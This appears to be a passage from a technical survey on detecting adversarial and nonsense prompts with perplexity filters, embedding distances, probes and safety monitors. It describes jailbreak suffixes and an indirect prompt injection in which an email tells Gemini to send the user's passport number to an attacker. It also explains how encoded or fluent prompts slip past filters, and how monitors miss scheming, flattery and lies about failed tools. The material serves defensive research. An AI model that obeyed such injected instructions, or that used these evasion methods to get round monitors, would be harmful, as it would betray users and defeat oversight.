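Random tokens are easy to catch this way because no model can predict them well. Gibberish found by search usually has high perplexity too, as Cherepanova and Zou found for their prompts, because the search doesn't optimise the prompt's probability unless its designer adds that as a second goal. In vision, by contrast, the search that produced Hein and colleagues' optimised noise raised the classifier's confidence, which is what a confidence-based detector measures.

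### Nonsense inside a longer prompt

Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a surprise of 3 nats each, followed by 20 nonsense tokens with a surprise of 10 nats each. The ordinary part has a perplexity of e³, or about 20, and the nonsense has a perplexity of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The average surprise over all 100 tokens is (80 × 3 + 20 × 10)/100 = 4.4 nats, which gives a perplexity of only 81. Harmless text can exceed that. For example, GPT-2 gives the sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, according to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024).

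A windowed filter reduces this dilution by splitting the prompt into short blocks, averaging the surprise within each block and using the highest average as the score. With blocks of 20 tokens, the nonsense in the example fills the last block, which averages 10 nats. If the nonsense began halfway through a block, that block would average 6.5 nats, a perplexity of 665. Shorter or overlapping blocks make this misalignment less likely.

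The shortest window is a single token. Scoring each token separately can help detect under-trained tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", because one token with a surprise of 15 nats raises the perplexity of a 50-token prompt only from 20 to 26. But a rare surname may be just as surprising, so a per-token score also flags more harmless text. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* combines each token's probability with information about its context. This helps because nonsense found by search tends to form one unbroken stretch, whereas a rare name usually has ordinary text around it.

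Scoring text in windows also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If each ordinary block has an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a document of 100 such blocks has a 39% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

### The first filters for prompts

Perplexity filters for chatbots appeared in 2023, in response to an attack that searches for a gibberish suffix that will make a chatbot answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with such suffixes and compared their GPT-2 perplexity with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attack prompts.

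Many of those ordinary prompts were very short, whereas a suffix makes a prompt longer. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test data. On a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for a fixed perplexity threshold of 1,000. A score that high implies almost no false alarms among the roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts. However, the length feature suits this type of attack. A random string of ten tokens would resemble the short, high-perplexity prompts that the classifier learned to accept.

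In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that flags prompts with high perplexity, using five open chat models to score their own input. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without an adversarial suffix. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with suffixes on every model. It also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions when it scored whole prompts, and 8.9% when it scored windows of ten tokens. The rate for windows ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% across models. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one harmless request in ten would be unacceptable, but that a filter could usefully pass suspicious prompts on to other defences.

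### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In both of these studies the suffix made up a large part of a short prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a more realistic case, in which Google's model reads an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to an attacker. One search produced instructions with strings of unreadable tokens, and two others produced readable text. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless emails caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the readable ones. Windows of 20 tokens gave the best balance and in one test caught 81% of the unreadable attacks without flagging any harmless email.

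The filter did much worse on Gemini 2.0, where the unreadable attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time, although the attackers had not adapted it to the filter. This figure is probably for the most successful string the search found, so a filter could block most of the strings and still get this result by missing one.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes found by search, many from methods that keep the text fluent. They compared these with 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to have a similar spread of perplexities, so that whole-prompt perplexity could not separate the two groups. On six open models, its AUROC was 0.46 to 0.51, while perplexity over the best window for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91. The best window length ranged from 1 to 15 tokens. Windows of 20 tokens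 did worst on every model because they mixed the suffix with too much ordinary text, so the 20-token window that worked for Gemini isn't best for every model.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a running sum, which needs no window length. At each position they take the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, subtract the median entropy over the system prompt and divide by a measure of the usual spread. The result, Zₜ, is positive when the model is less certain than usual. The detector then updates

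Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

and flags the prompt once *W* passes a threshold. If *Z* alternates between +1 and −1, the sum keeps returning to zero. If *Z* then stays at +1 for 20 tokens, the sum reaches 20, although none of those tokens is unusual on its own.

The running sum had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91 and matched or beat the best window on five of the six models. On LLaMA-2 7B, a running sum of the tokens' surprise, without entropy, did better, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.88. But the researchers had used examples of every attack method to choose the thresholds. When they left out one method and tested the detector on it, the running sum was no more accurate than windows.

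The rise in entropy also shows that the models became less confident while reading the suffixes. Kervadec and colleagues found more confident predictions after prompts produced by a search than after normal prompts, but they measured confidence only at the end of the prompt, where the search had optimised the prediction.

### When unfamiliar images get a high probability

All these filters assume that strange inputs get low probabilities, but experiments with images show that this assumption can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow generates images and can also compute the probability density of any image. The researchers expressed this density in bits per dimension, the average surprise per colour value, so a lower number means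 a more probable image.

| Input to Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.46 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 2.39 |
| Images of a single constant value | 0.59 |

Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap between the first two rows makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as probable as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A filter that rejected improbable images would therefore have rejected photographs like those the model was trained on before it rejected house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in two other types of generative model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. When they trained Glow on house numbers, however, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher probability than house numbers.

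Their explanation is that the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around that average. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². For data with the same mean but variance *v*, the average log-density is

−½ ln(2πσ²) − v/(2σ²)

which rises as *v* falls. Data that stays close to the mean therefore scores higher than the model's own training data. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow. They also confirmed that making photographs greyer, which reduces their variance, raises their probability.

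The same thing can happen with sequences. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.003%. Nearly all real sequences contain some tails because there are far more sequences with tails, even though each one is less probable than 100 heads.

### Repetitive and encoded text

A repeated token is the text equivalent of an image with one constant value. The search that Alon and Kamfonas used starts with a suffix of 20 exclamation marks. Prompts that still had this suffix got a perplexity below 18, because after a few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict. These suffixes were harmless, but long repetition can make models stray from their task, as described earlier, and a filter that flags only improbable text would let it through.

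Repetition can also hide random nonsense. Suppose a prompt contains the same string of 50 random tokens five times, and each token in the first copy has a loss of 12 nats. The model's induction heads let it predict the later copies with almost no loss. The average is then about 2.4 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 11, lower than that of the ordinary text in the first example. A windowed filter would still flag the first copy.

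Encoded text can be predictable without any exact repetition. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including Base64, leetspeak and binary digits. Perplexity under three small models from 2024 and 2025 did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from normal ones. One reason may be that text with few distinct symbols can have low perplexity. In binary text, if each token is a single digit, a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability has a perplexity of only 2 (0.69 nats per token), even if it cannot decode the message.

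Zychlinski and Kainan had much more success by measuring characters per token, which requires only the tokeniser. Byte-pair encoding creates long tokens for common strings, so it has to build unusual strings from short pieces. A 613-character English passage needed 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. After they shifted every letter three places along the alphabet, it needed 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. A threshold of 2.7 to 2.9, depending on the tokeniser, separated normal from encoded prompts with over 99% accuracy. However, this method would probably miss many strings of random tokens, because a tokeniser's vocabulary contains many long words.

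### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio tries to remove the advantage that simple inputs have. It compares the main model's probability *p* with the probability *p₀* from a background model:

LR(x) = (1/T) · (ln p(x) − ln p₀(x))

The main model is trained on the kind of text the system should accept, and the background model on broader or deliberately corrupted text. Both assign high probability to repetition and low probability to random tokens, so these effects largely cancel. Suppose a bank's filter produces the following figures, in nats per token.

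| Input | Surprise, main model | Surprise, background model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a bank card | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Repeated exclamation marks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random tokens | 12 | 12 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 accepts the question and flags both kinds of nonsense, which no single perplexity limit from above could do.

The ratio requires two models to process every input. Ganguly and colleagues describe the computation this takes for language models as prohibitive, and point out that the method relies on the background model to cover every kind of abnormal input. The two models also need to differ. They would for a bank's assistant, which has a narrow subject, but a general chatbot should accept almost any meaningful text, so a background model would add little. Using a uniform distribution as the background removes the need for a second model, but it gives every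 token the same probability, so the ratio then ranks inputs exactly as perplexity does.

### Flagging text that is too predictable

A typicality test keeps one model but sets limits on both sides. It flags an input if

| −(1/T) · ln p(x) − H | > ε

where *H* is the average surprise per token in a reference collection of normal text, and ε is the permitted difference. In the coin example, *H* is 0.33 nats per flip. A sequence of 100 heads has a surprise of only 0.11 nats per flip, so a test with ε = 0.1 flags it for being too probable.

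Suppose *H* is 3 nats for a prompt and ε is 2, so the test accepts averages from 1 to 5 nats. It flags a long run of exclamation marks at 0.1 nats and random tokens at 10, but it accepts the diluted prompt from the first example at 4.4. It can also rate a mixture of two abnormal parts as normal. If 70 repeated tokens average nearly 0 nats and 30 nonsense tokens average 10, the overall average is about 3. Applying the test to separate windows would help, but averages over short windows vary more, so they need a larger ε.

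The test takes little computation, but someone has to collect the reference text and keep it up to date. The lower limit also creates a new kind of false alarm, because a famous poem, a standard software licence or a table with many identical rows can be highly predictable. Ganguly and colleagues add that neither likelihood ratios nor typicality tests have fully solved the problems of high-dimensional data.

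### Ordinary text that looks improbable

The more familiar problem is false alarms at the upper limit, which a single typing error can cause. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raised its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas, who also used GPT-2, found that a limit of about 1,000 worked best, so this sentence would be flagged.

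Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity for short prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. Some one-word replies that make sense in a conversation, such as "Yes" and "Continue", had no valid perplexity because GPT-2 had no earlier token from which to predict them. The Gemini evaluation warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may need different thresholds from ordinary prose. Its 1% false-alarm rate applies only to emails, and neither study measured a separate rate for each kind of unusual text.

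Perplexity can differ more between ordinary texts than it does between a text with an attack and the same text without one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that an attack on Qwen2.5 raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts. The texts varied so much that any fixed threshold would have missed many attacks or flagged many harmless inputs. Alshaalan and Rodrigues needed only two collections of ordinary prompts, one of multilingual questions and one of general instructions, to match the perplexities of their fluent attacks.

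Counting characters per token also produces false alarms, because Chinese and Arabic text splits into short tokens and the simple threshold misclassifies it as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest first identifying such scripts with GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits one of their characters into several tokens. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

How improbable a text is depends heavily on the model and the context. A line of codes and timestamps in a computer log may be improbable under a general model but routine for the machine that wrote it. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model trained on normal logs and computes the perplexity of each new entry given earlier ones. Routine entries should then have low perplexity, and an entry caused by an attack should have high perplexity. The same approach could reduce false alarms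 for code or a rare language, but a general chatbot would need suitable reference text for every kind of input it accepts.

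## Measuring distance from familiar text inside a model

A perplexity filter scores a text by the probabilities of its tokens, so it can pass repetitive text as normal. A detector can instead use the vectors that a network computes from the text, and flag a new text if its vector lies far from those of many familiar texts. The vectors can be hidden states of the language model itself or embeddings from an encoder, a separate and usually smaller network that turns a whole text into one vector.

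### Three ways to measure distance

Straight-line distance from the average vector for familiar texts is a poor measure of how unusual a text is, because vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a vector has only two coordinates, both averaging 0 over familiar texts, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A text at (15, 0) is 15 units from the average but only 1.5 standard deviations away. A text at (0, 5) is closer, at 5 units, but more unusual, because it is 5 standard deviations away.

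The Mahalanobis distance takes the usual spread into account:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here *z* is the new text's vector, μ is the average over familiar texts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by that coordinate's variance and adds up the results. The two texts then score 2.25 and 25. (Strictly, this is the squared distance, but many papers use it under the same name.)

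Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and most of them may have nothing to do with whether a text is familiar. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that these irrelevant directions can drown out the useful ones. They simulated data in which normal and abnormal points differed in only one of many dimensions, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83. Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a broader background collection:

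RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

In the simulation, this raised the AUROC to 1.00. A two-dimensional example shows why it helps. Suppose the familiar texts are news articles, the first coordinate reflects topic, and the second reflects layout. Among news articles, both coordinates have a variance of 1. In a background collection of web pages, the topic coordinate has a variance of 16, but the layout coordinate still has a variance of 1.

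| Text | Position | Distance to news | Distance to web pages | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article with an odd layout | (0, 3) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Recipe | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Gibberish | (0, 20) | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance is larger for the news article than for the recipe, and the relative distance corrects this. But the relative distance also gives the gibberish a score of 0, because the gibberish in this example is equally far from both collections. The relative distance works well for separating one kind of normal text from another, but it could miss text that resembles neither.

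Both distances summarise familiar text by an average and a spread, which works badly if the texts form separate clusters. If half the familiar texts lie near −5 and half near +5, the average is 0, so a text at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero although no familiar text is close to it. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the *k*-th closest familiar text, which here is about 5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a version for images that first scales every vector to length 1. Scaling discards the original lengths, which might have helped detection, since Kang and colleagues found that strange inputs tend to produce smaller hidden states.

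### Results on summaries, translations and topics

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied these distances to models that write text. One was a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". The researchers averaged the hidden states of all the input tokens and measured the distance to BBC articles, using general web text as the background. The table gives AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles.

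| Input | Perplexity of the summary | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Perplexity here is computed on the model's own summary, so it measures the model's confidence in what it wrote. The model was slightly more confident on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles than on the familiar BBC articles, but the distances still showed a difference.

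Results were similar for an English–French translation model, where the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, but only 0.39 on legal texts. The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other set did, which may be why they were scored as familiar.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested whether a model detects unfamiliar text better after being trained on the familiar text's task. They used posts from 20 online discussion groups as familiar text and seven other datasets, such as film reviews and customer requests, as unfamiliar text. With the original RoBERTa model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the seven datasets and 0.990 on the other. After standard training to sort the posts by topic, the AUROC fell to between 0.945 and 0.981. The original model keeps each dataset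 in its own cluster, but training on topics splits the familiar cluster into smaller ones, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps between them.

The result reversed when all the texts came from one source. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news items into familiar and unfamiliar categories. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.550 with the original model but 0.877 after training on the familiar categories. So the original model's vectors mainly reflect the type of text. This should help detect gibberish, which differs from ordinary prose more than film reviews differ from discussion posts, but the study did not test gibberish.

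### When averaging hides the strange tokens

Averaging the hidden states of all tokens causes the same problem as averaging their surprise, because a few strange tokens can have little effect on the average when the rest are normal. Hidden states can also cancel out. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. Each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each abnormal text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the groups.

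Their solution is to learn directions and give more weight to tokens that point along them. For example, along the direction (1, 1), the tokens of a normal text have values of 2 and −2. Softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, for a weighted average of 1.93. Both tokens of an abnormal text have a value of 0, so their average is 0. If all tokens get equal weight, the method can reduce to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

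On a summarisation task much like the one in the 2022 study, the new method accepted an average of 4.7% of unfamiliar texts when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.7% of unfamiliar texts and the nearest-neighbour distance 60.6%. On translation, the new method still accepted 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a simpler alternative for models that control robots. The method computes a separate Mahalanobis distance for each token position and uses the largest as the score, so a single abnormal position is enough to raise the score.

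### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues recently built T3 ("Trust The Typical") to detect harmful prompts without training on any. It learns what safe prompts look like and flags prompts that differ from them.

T3 embeds each prompt with three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and scales each embedding to length 1. It then compares the prompt with a reference collection of safe prompts. It draws a sphere around each reference prompt, with a radius equal to the distance to the *k*-th nearest other reference prompt. The sphere around the new prompt extends to the *k*-th nearest other prompt in the batch under test. Four features describe how these spheres overlap.

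| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies inside any reference prompt's sphere |
| Density | How many reference prompts' spheres contain the new prompt, as a scaled count |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's sphere |
| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's sphere contains any reference prompt |

Three encoders with four features each give twelve numbers per prompt. A density model learns which combinations of these numbers are usual for safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tried a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the data. They used about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections, although about 1,000 were enough for an AUROC of around 0.90 on most tests.

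The table shows how many harmful prompts T3 missed when it accepted 95% of safe ones, with a range for the two density models. The other columns show AUROCs, with T3's taken from the SVM version. OpenMax needs known categories, which prompts don't have, so the researchers first trained a classifier to separate safe text from artificial background data.

| Test set | Missed by T3 | T3 | OpenMax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
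|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0–2.5% | 0.994 | 0.604 | 0.726 | 0.803 |
| AdvBench | 15.8–17.3% | 0.958 | 0.368 | 0.272 | 0.425 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4–53.6% | 0.862 | 0.586 | 0.536 | 0.672 |
| HarmBench | 58.5–67.0% | 0.810 | 0.490 | 0.415 | 0.560 |
| BeaverTails | 78.5–87.6% | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.252 | 0.221 |
| XSTest | 81.4–87.6% | 0.580 | 0.631 | 0.229 | 0.450 |

T3 did very well on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, but missed most of the harmful requests in XSTest. None of the tests used random tokens or other gibberish.

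The paper calls the percentages of missed prompts FPR@95. It defines the term as the share of safe prompts flagged, but its figures fit the share of harmful prompts missed. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the paper gives an FPR@95 of 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The 2.0% for OffensEval therefore means that T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts.

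T3's success also depends on the other prompts in the batch. With *k* = 5 and a batch of 1,000 ordinary prompts, each new prompt's sphere should contain about 0.5% of the reference prompts. If the batch holds 1,000 similar attacks, they lie close together, so their spheres shrink and may contain no reference prompts. A single attack among ordinary prompts would have a larger sphere and might look more normal. When the researchers used only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, T3 missed 21% to 35% of harmful prompts on four test sets, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% with all four features. Most of T3's advantage thus came from recall and coverage, and benchmarks full of similar prompts may exaggerate it.

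The choice of encoder also matters. With a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters, the SVM version missed 41.1% of the offensive posts in OffensEval.

### Why harmful text can look more typical than safe text

An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector tends to rank the two groups backwards. On AdvBench, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.272, so it rated the safe prompt as stranger than the harmful one in about 73% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.728, but would lower the result on OffensEval from 0.726 to 0.274. Choosing the right direction therefore requires knowing in advance which kind of harmful text will arrive.

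One explanation is that safe prompts are extremely varied, while a collection of harmful requests may consist of short, fluent instructions on a few subjects. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, shows how this can reverse a ranking. A group's average squared distance from the reference has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

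Suppose safe prompts are centred on the reference average with a variance of 2, so their average squared distance from it is 2. If harmful prompts are centred one unit away with a variance of 0.5, their average squared distance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. By this measure, the harmful prompts are closer to the reference average than the safe prompts are, on average, even though their centre is further away.

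Saghir found this pattern in real text, using nine features that describe how hidden states change from layer to layer in Qwen3-0.6B. The features contained useful information, since a classifier trained on labelled examples could use them to separate hateful tweets from other tweets with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from normal tweets gave an AUROC of 0.444, which means hateful tweets tended to look more typical than normal ones. Ironic tweets did too, with an AUROC of 0.435. When Saghir artificially gave the two groups being compared the same spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545 for hateful tweets but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam messages. Equalising the spread therefore doesn't always help, and it requires labels.

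The length of a text can distort results in the other direction. One detector's AUROC for spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, so much of its apparent performance had come from differences in length. Tests on gibberish would need the same control, since a detector tested on random strings of 40 tokens and ordinary prompts of 200 might only be measuring length.

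It is unclear whether random strings would be ranked backwards. They vary widely as text, but an encoder might place them all in a small region because it has learned to represent meaning, which they lack. If that region were close to the average of ordinary prompts, the Mahalanobis distance would rate the strings as typical.

### Harmful text or just a different dataset

Most tests of T3 take safe prompts from one set of sources and harmful prompts from another. A high score may therefore reflect differences in subject, style or length. Lee and Kang found this problem in image detectors, which had partly learned to recognise particular datasets.

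T3's results on specialised subjects are open to the same doubt. It had an AUROC of over 0.99 for harmful prompts about computer code and human resources, although its reference collection contained only general prompts. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful text has a recognisable pattern across subjects. But these tests compared the harmful prompts only with general ones, and a harmless question about a company's leave policy also differs from general prompts.

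Two other experiments in the paper suggest that detection depends heavily on the type of text. When the familiar texts were mathematics problems and the unfamiliar ones were about cooking, literature or philosophy, nearly all the detectors were almost perfect. In the other experiment, both groups were responses from one dataset. The responses people had preferred counted as safe and the ones they had rejected counted as harmful, and every detector performed close to chance. The researchers attribute this failure to profanity in many of the "safe" responses.

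The best evidence that T3 responds to harm itself comes from OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake and a smaller set of toxic prompts. The researchers trained T3 on 3,500 of the harmless prompts, then tested it on other harmless prompts and 600 toxic prompts from the same benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, and it missed 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts. The harmless and toxic prompts may still differ in style, but much less than prompts from unrelated datasets do.

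*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a design that checks whether an input is unusual separately from whether it is harmful. The design averages the hidden states of known safe prompts and, separately, those of known unsafe prompts. It then measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to each average and flags the input as unfamiliar only if both distances exceed a threshold. A typical harmful request is close to the unsafe average, so it counts as familiar and is handled by the ordinary safety classifier. Gibberish should count as unfamiliar if it is far from both averages.

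### What distance adds to a safety monitor

A safety monitor reads a conversation and flags unsafe behaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses its benchmark, MOOD, to test whether an anomaly score helps a monitor catch failures missing from its training data. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier, the guard model, to label conversations as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about failed software tools.

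The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's last hidden state and those of safe training conversations. The researchers added it to the guard model's score, giving it the largest weight that didn't make the monitor worse at catching familiar unsafe conversations. They set all thresholds to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

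| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

Adding perplexity raised the average to 39.2%. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor combined with both anomaly scores did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But the combined monitors still missed nearly all the insecure code and the lies about tools. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training, so unfamiliar conversations may end up with hidden states similar to those of familiar ones. The same could happen with gibberish.

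The researchers also translated safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often the monitors flagged unusual but harmless text. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the rate to 98.4%, although the threshold was set to flag only 1% of familiar safe conversations. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. Developers can therefore reduce false alarms from a known source with a few examples, but they must first identify the source.

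This result casts doubt on T3's performance in other languages. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 for toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, but the comparison set was one general collection of safe prompts, not safe prompts in the same language. Some of the score may therefore reflect unfamiliar language rather than toxicity.

MOOD contains no nonsense either, and its closest equivalent to an unreadable prompt is Swahili. A detector that reacts to anything unusual detects harm poorly, but the same sensitivity helps it catch gibberish, although it is difficult to do this without also flagging Swahili.

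### Trained probes and signs of recognition

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states using labelled examples. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, built one to detect jailbreaks. They stacked the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional array indexed by prompt, token position and coordinate. They used tensor decomposition to reduce the array to a few recurring patterns, and a classifier identified jailbreaks by the strength of each pattern in a prompt. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, they skipped the layers where these patterns were strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts.

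The probe learned from jailbreaks and harmless prompts only. It would have to place gibberish in one of these two groups.

Probes can detect nonsense if they are trained on examples of it. Kervadec and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of human-written prompts and prompts found by search, and it could distinguish the two at any layer of the model. But the experiments with RoBERTa suggest that a classifier trained on one kind of nonsense may fail to detect another.

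Other signals indicate whether a model has learned about the subject of a text. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some "known" features became active at the names of people, films or places the model had learned about, and some "unknown" features at names it hadn't. Strengthening an "unknown" feature could make the model decline to answer about a famous name, and strengthening a "known" feature could make it invent facts about an obscure one.

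These features are closely connected to the decision to answer, so they could be useful as a warning sign. But the experiments used names in fluent text, so they provide evidence about unanswerable questions, not nonsense. If a random string contains no name, the "unknown" feature might stay inactive. A random string may also contain a famous name by chance, and the model could then treat the prompt as being about a familiar subject.

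## What a detector can promise when inputs are chosen to evade it

A detector may have to catch nonsense that arrives by accident, such as a corrupted file, or that someone chose because the detector accepts it. If it misses one random string in a thousand, a damaged file that produces one such string has a 0.1% chance of passing. But someone who can test 5,000 random strings has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that passes, and a search guided by the detector's score would usually need far fewer tries. AUROC and FPR@95 are measured on a fixed set of inputs, so they don't show how often a detector fails when someone is searching for inputs it misses.

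### What familiar examples can teach

Most detectors learn from normal inputs only. Fang, Li and colleagues study when this can work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of normal examples grows. The same algorithm must succeed for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions under consideration.

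When the distributions of normal and abnormal inputs overlap, normal examples alone may not be enough to find the detector that makes the fewest errors. Suppose the message "ok" makes up 20% of normal inputs and 50% of abnormal ones. Accepting it causes fewer errors if less than about 29% of all inputs are abnormal, and rejecting it causes fewer if the share is higher. Normal examples contain no information about that share, so no number of them can determine which choice is better.

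Removing the overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detection by thresholding the softmax, ODIN or energy score of a fully connected network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Token strings of limited length meet this condition, but it helps little in practice. A detector that accepts only inputs it has seen before never accepts an abnormal one and eventually recognises nearly all the normal ones. With 1,000 equally common normal inputs, it would wrongly reject 37% of them after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 5,000. But people might write far too many different texts to collect in this way.

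Assuming a minimum distance between normal and abnormal inputs is more useful. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection is learnable if every abnormal input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The detector accepts an input only if it is within τ of a normal training example. No abnormal input is that close, so the detector rejects them all, and it rejects fewer normal inputs as training examples accumulate.

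This guarantee would hold even against an attacker, as long as the attacker's meaningless inputs also stayed far from meaningful ones. But an attacker has no reason to choose such inputs. Even without an attacker, text doesn't reliably meet this condition, because changing one token can turn a sensible sentence into a meaningless one.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores are flawed no matter how much data a developer has. Softmax and energy scores reflect whether a classifier is unsure which label fits, and distance scores reflect whether its hidden states are unusual. Neither property is the same as the input having come from a different distribution.

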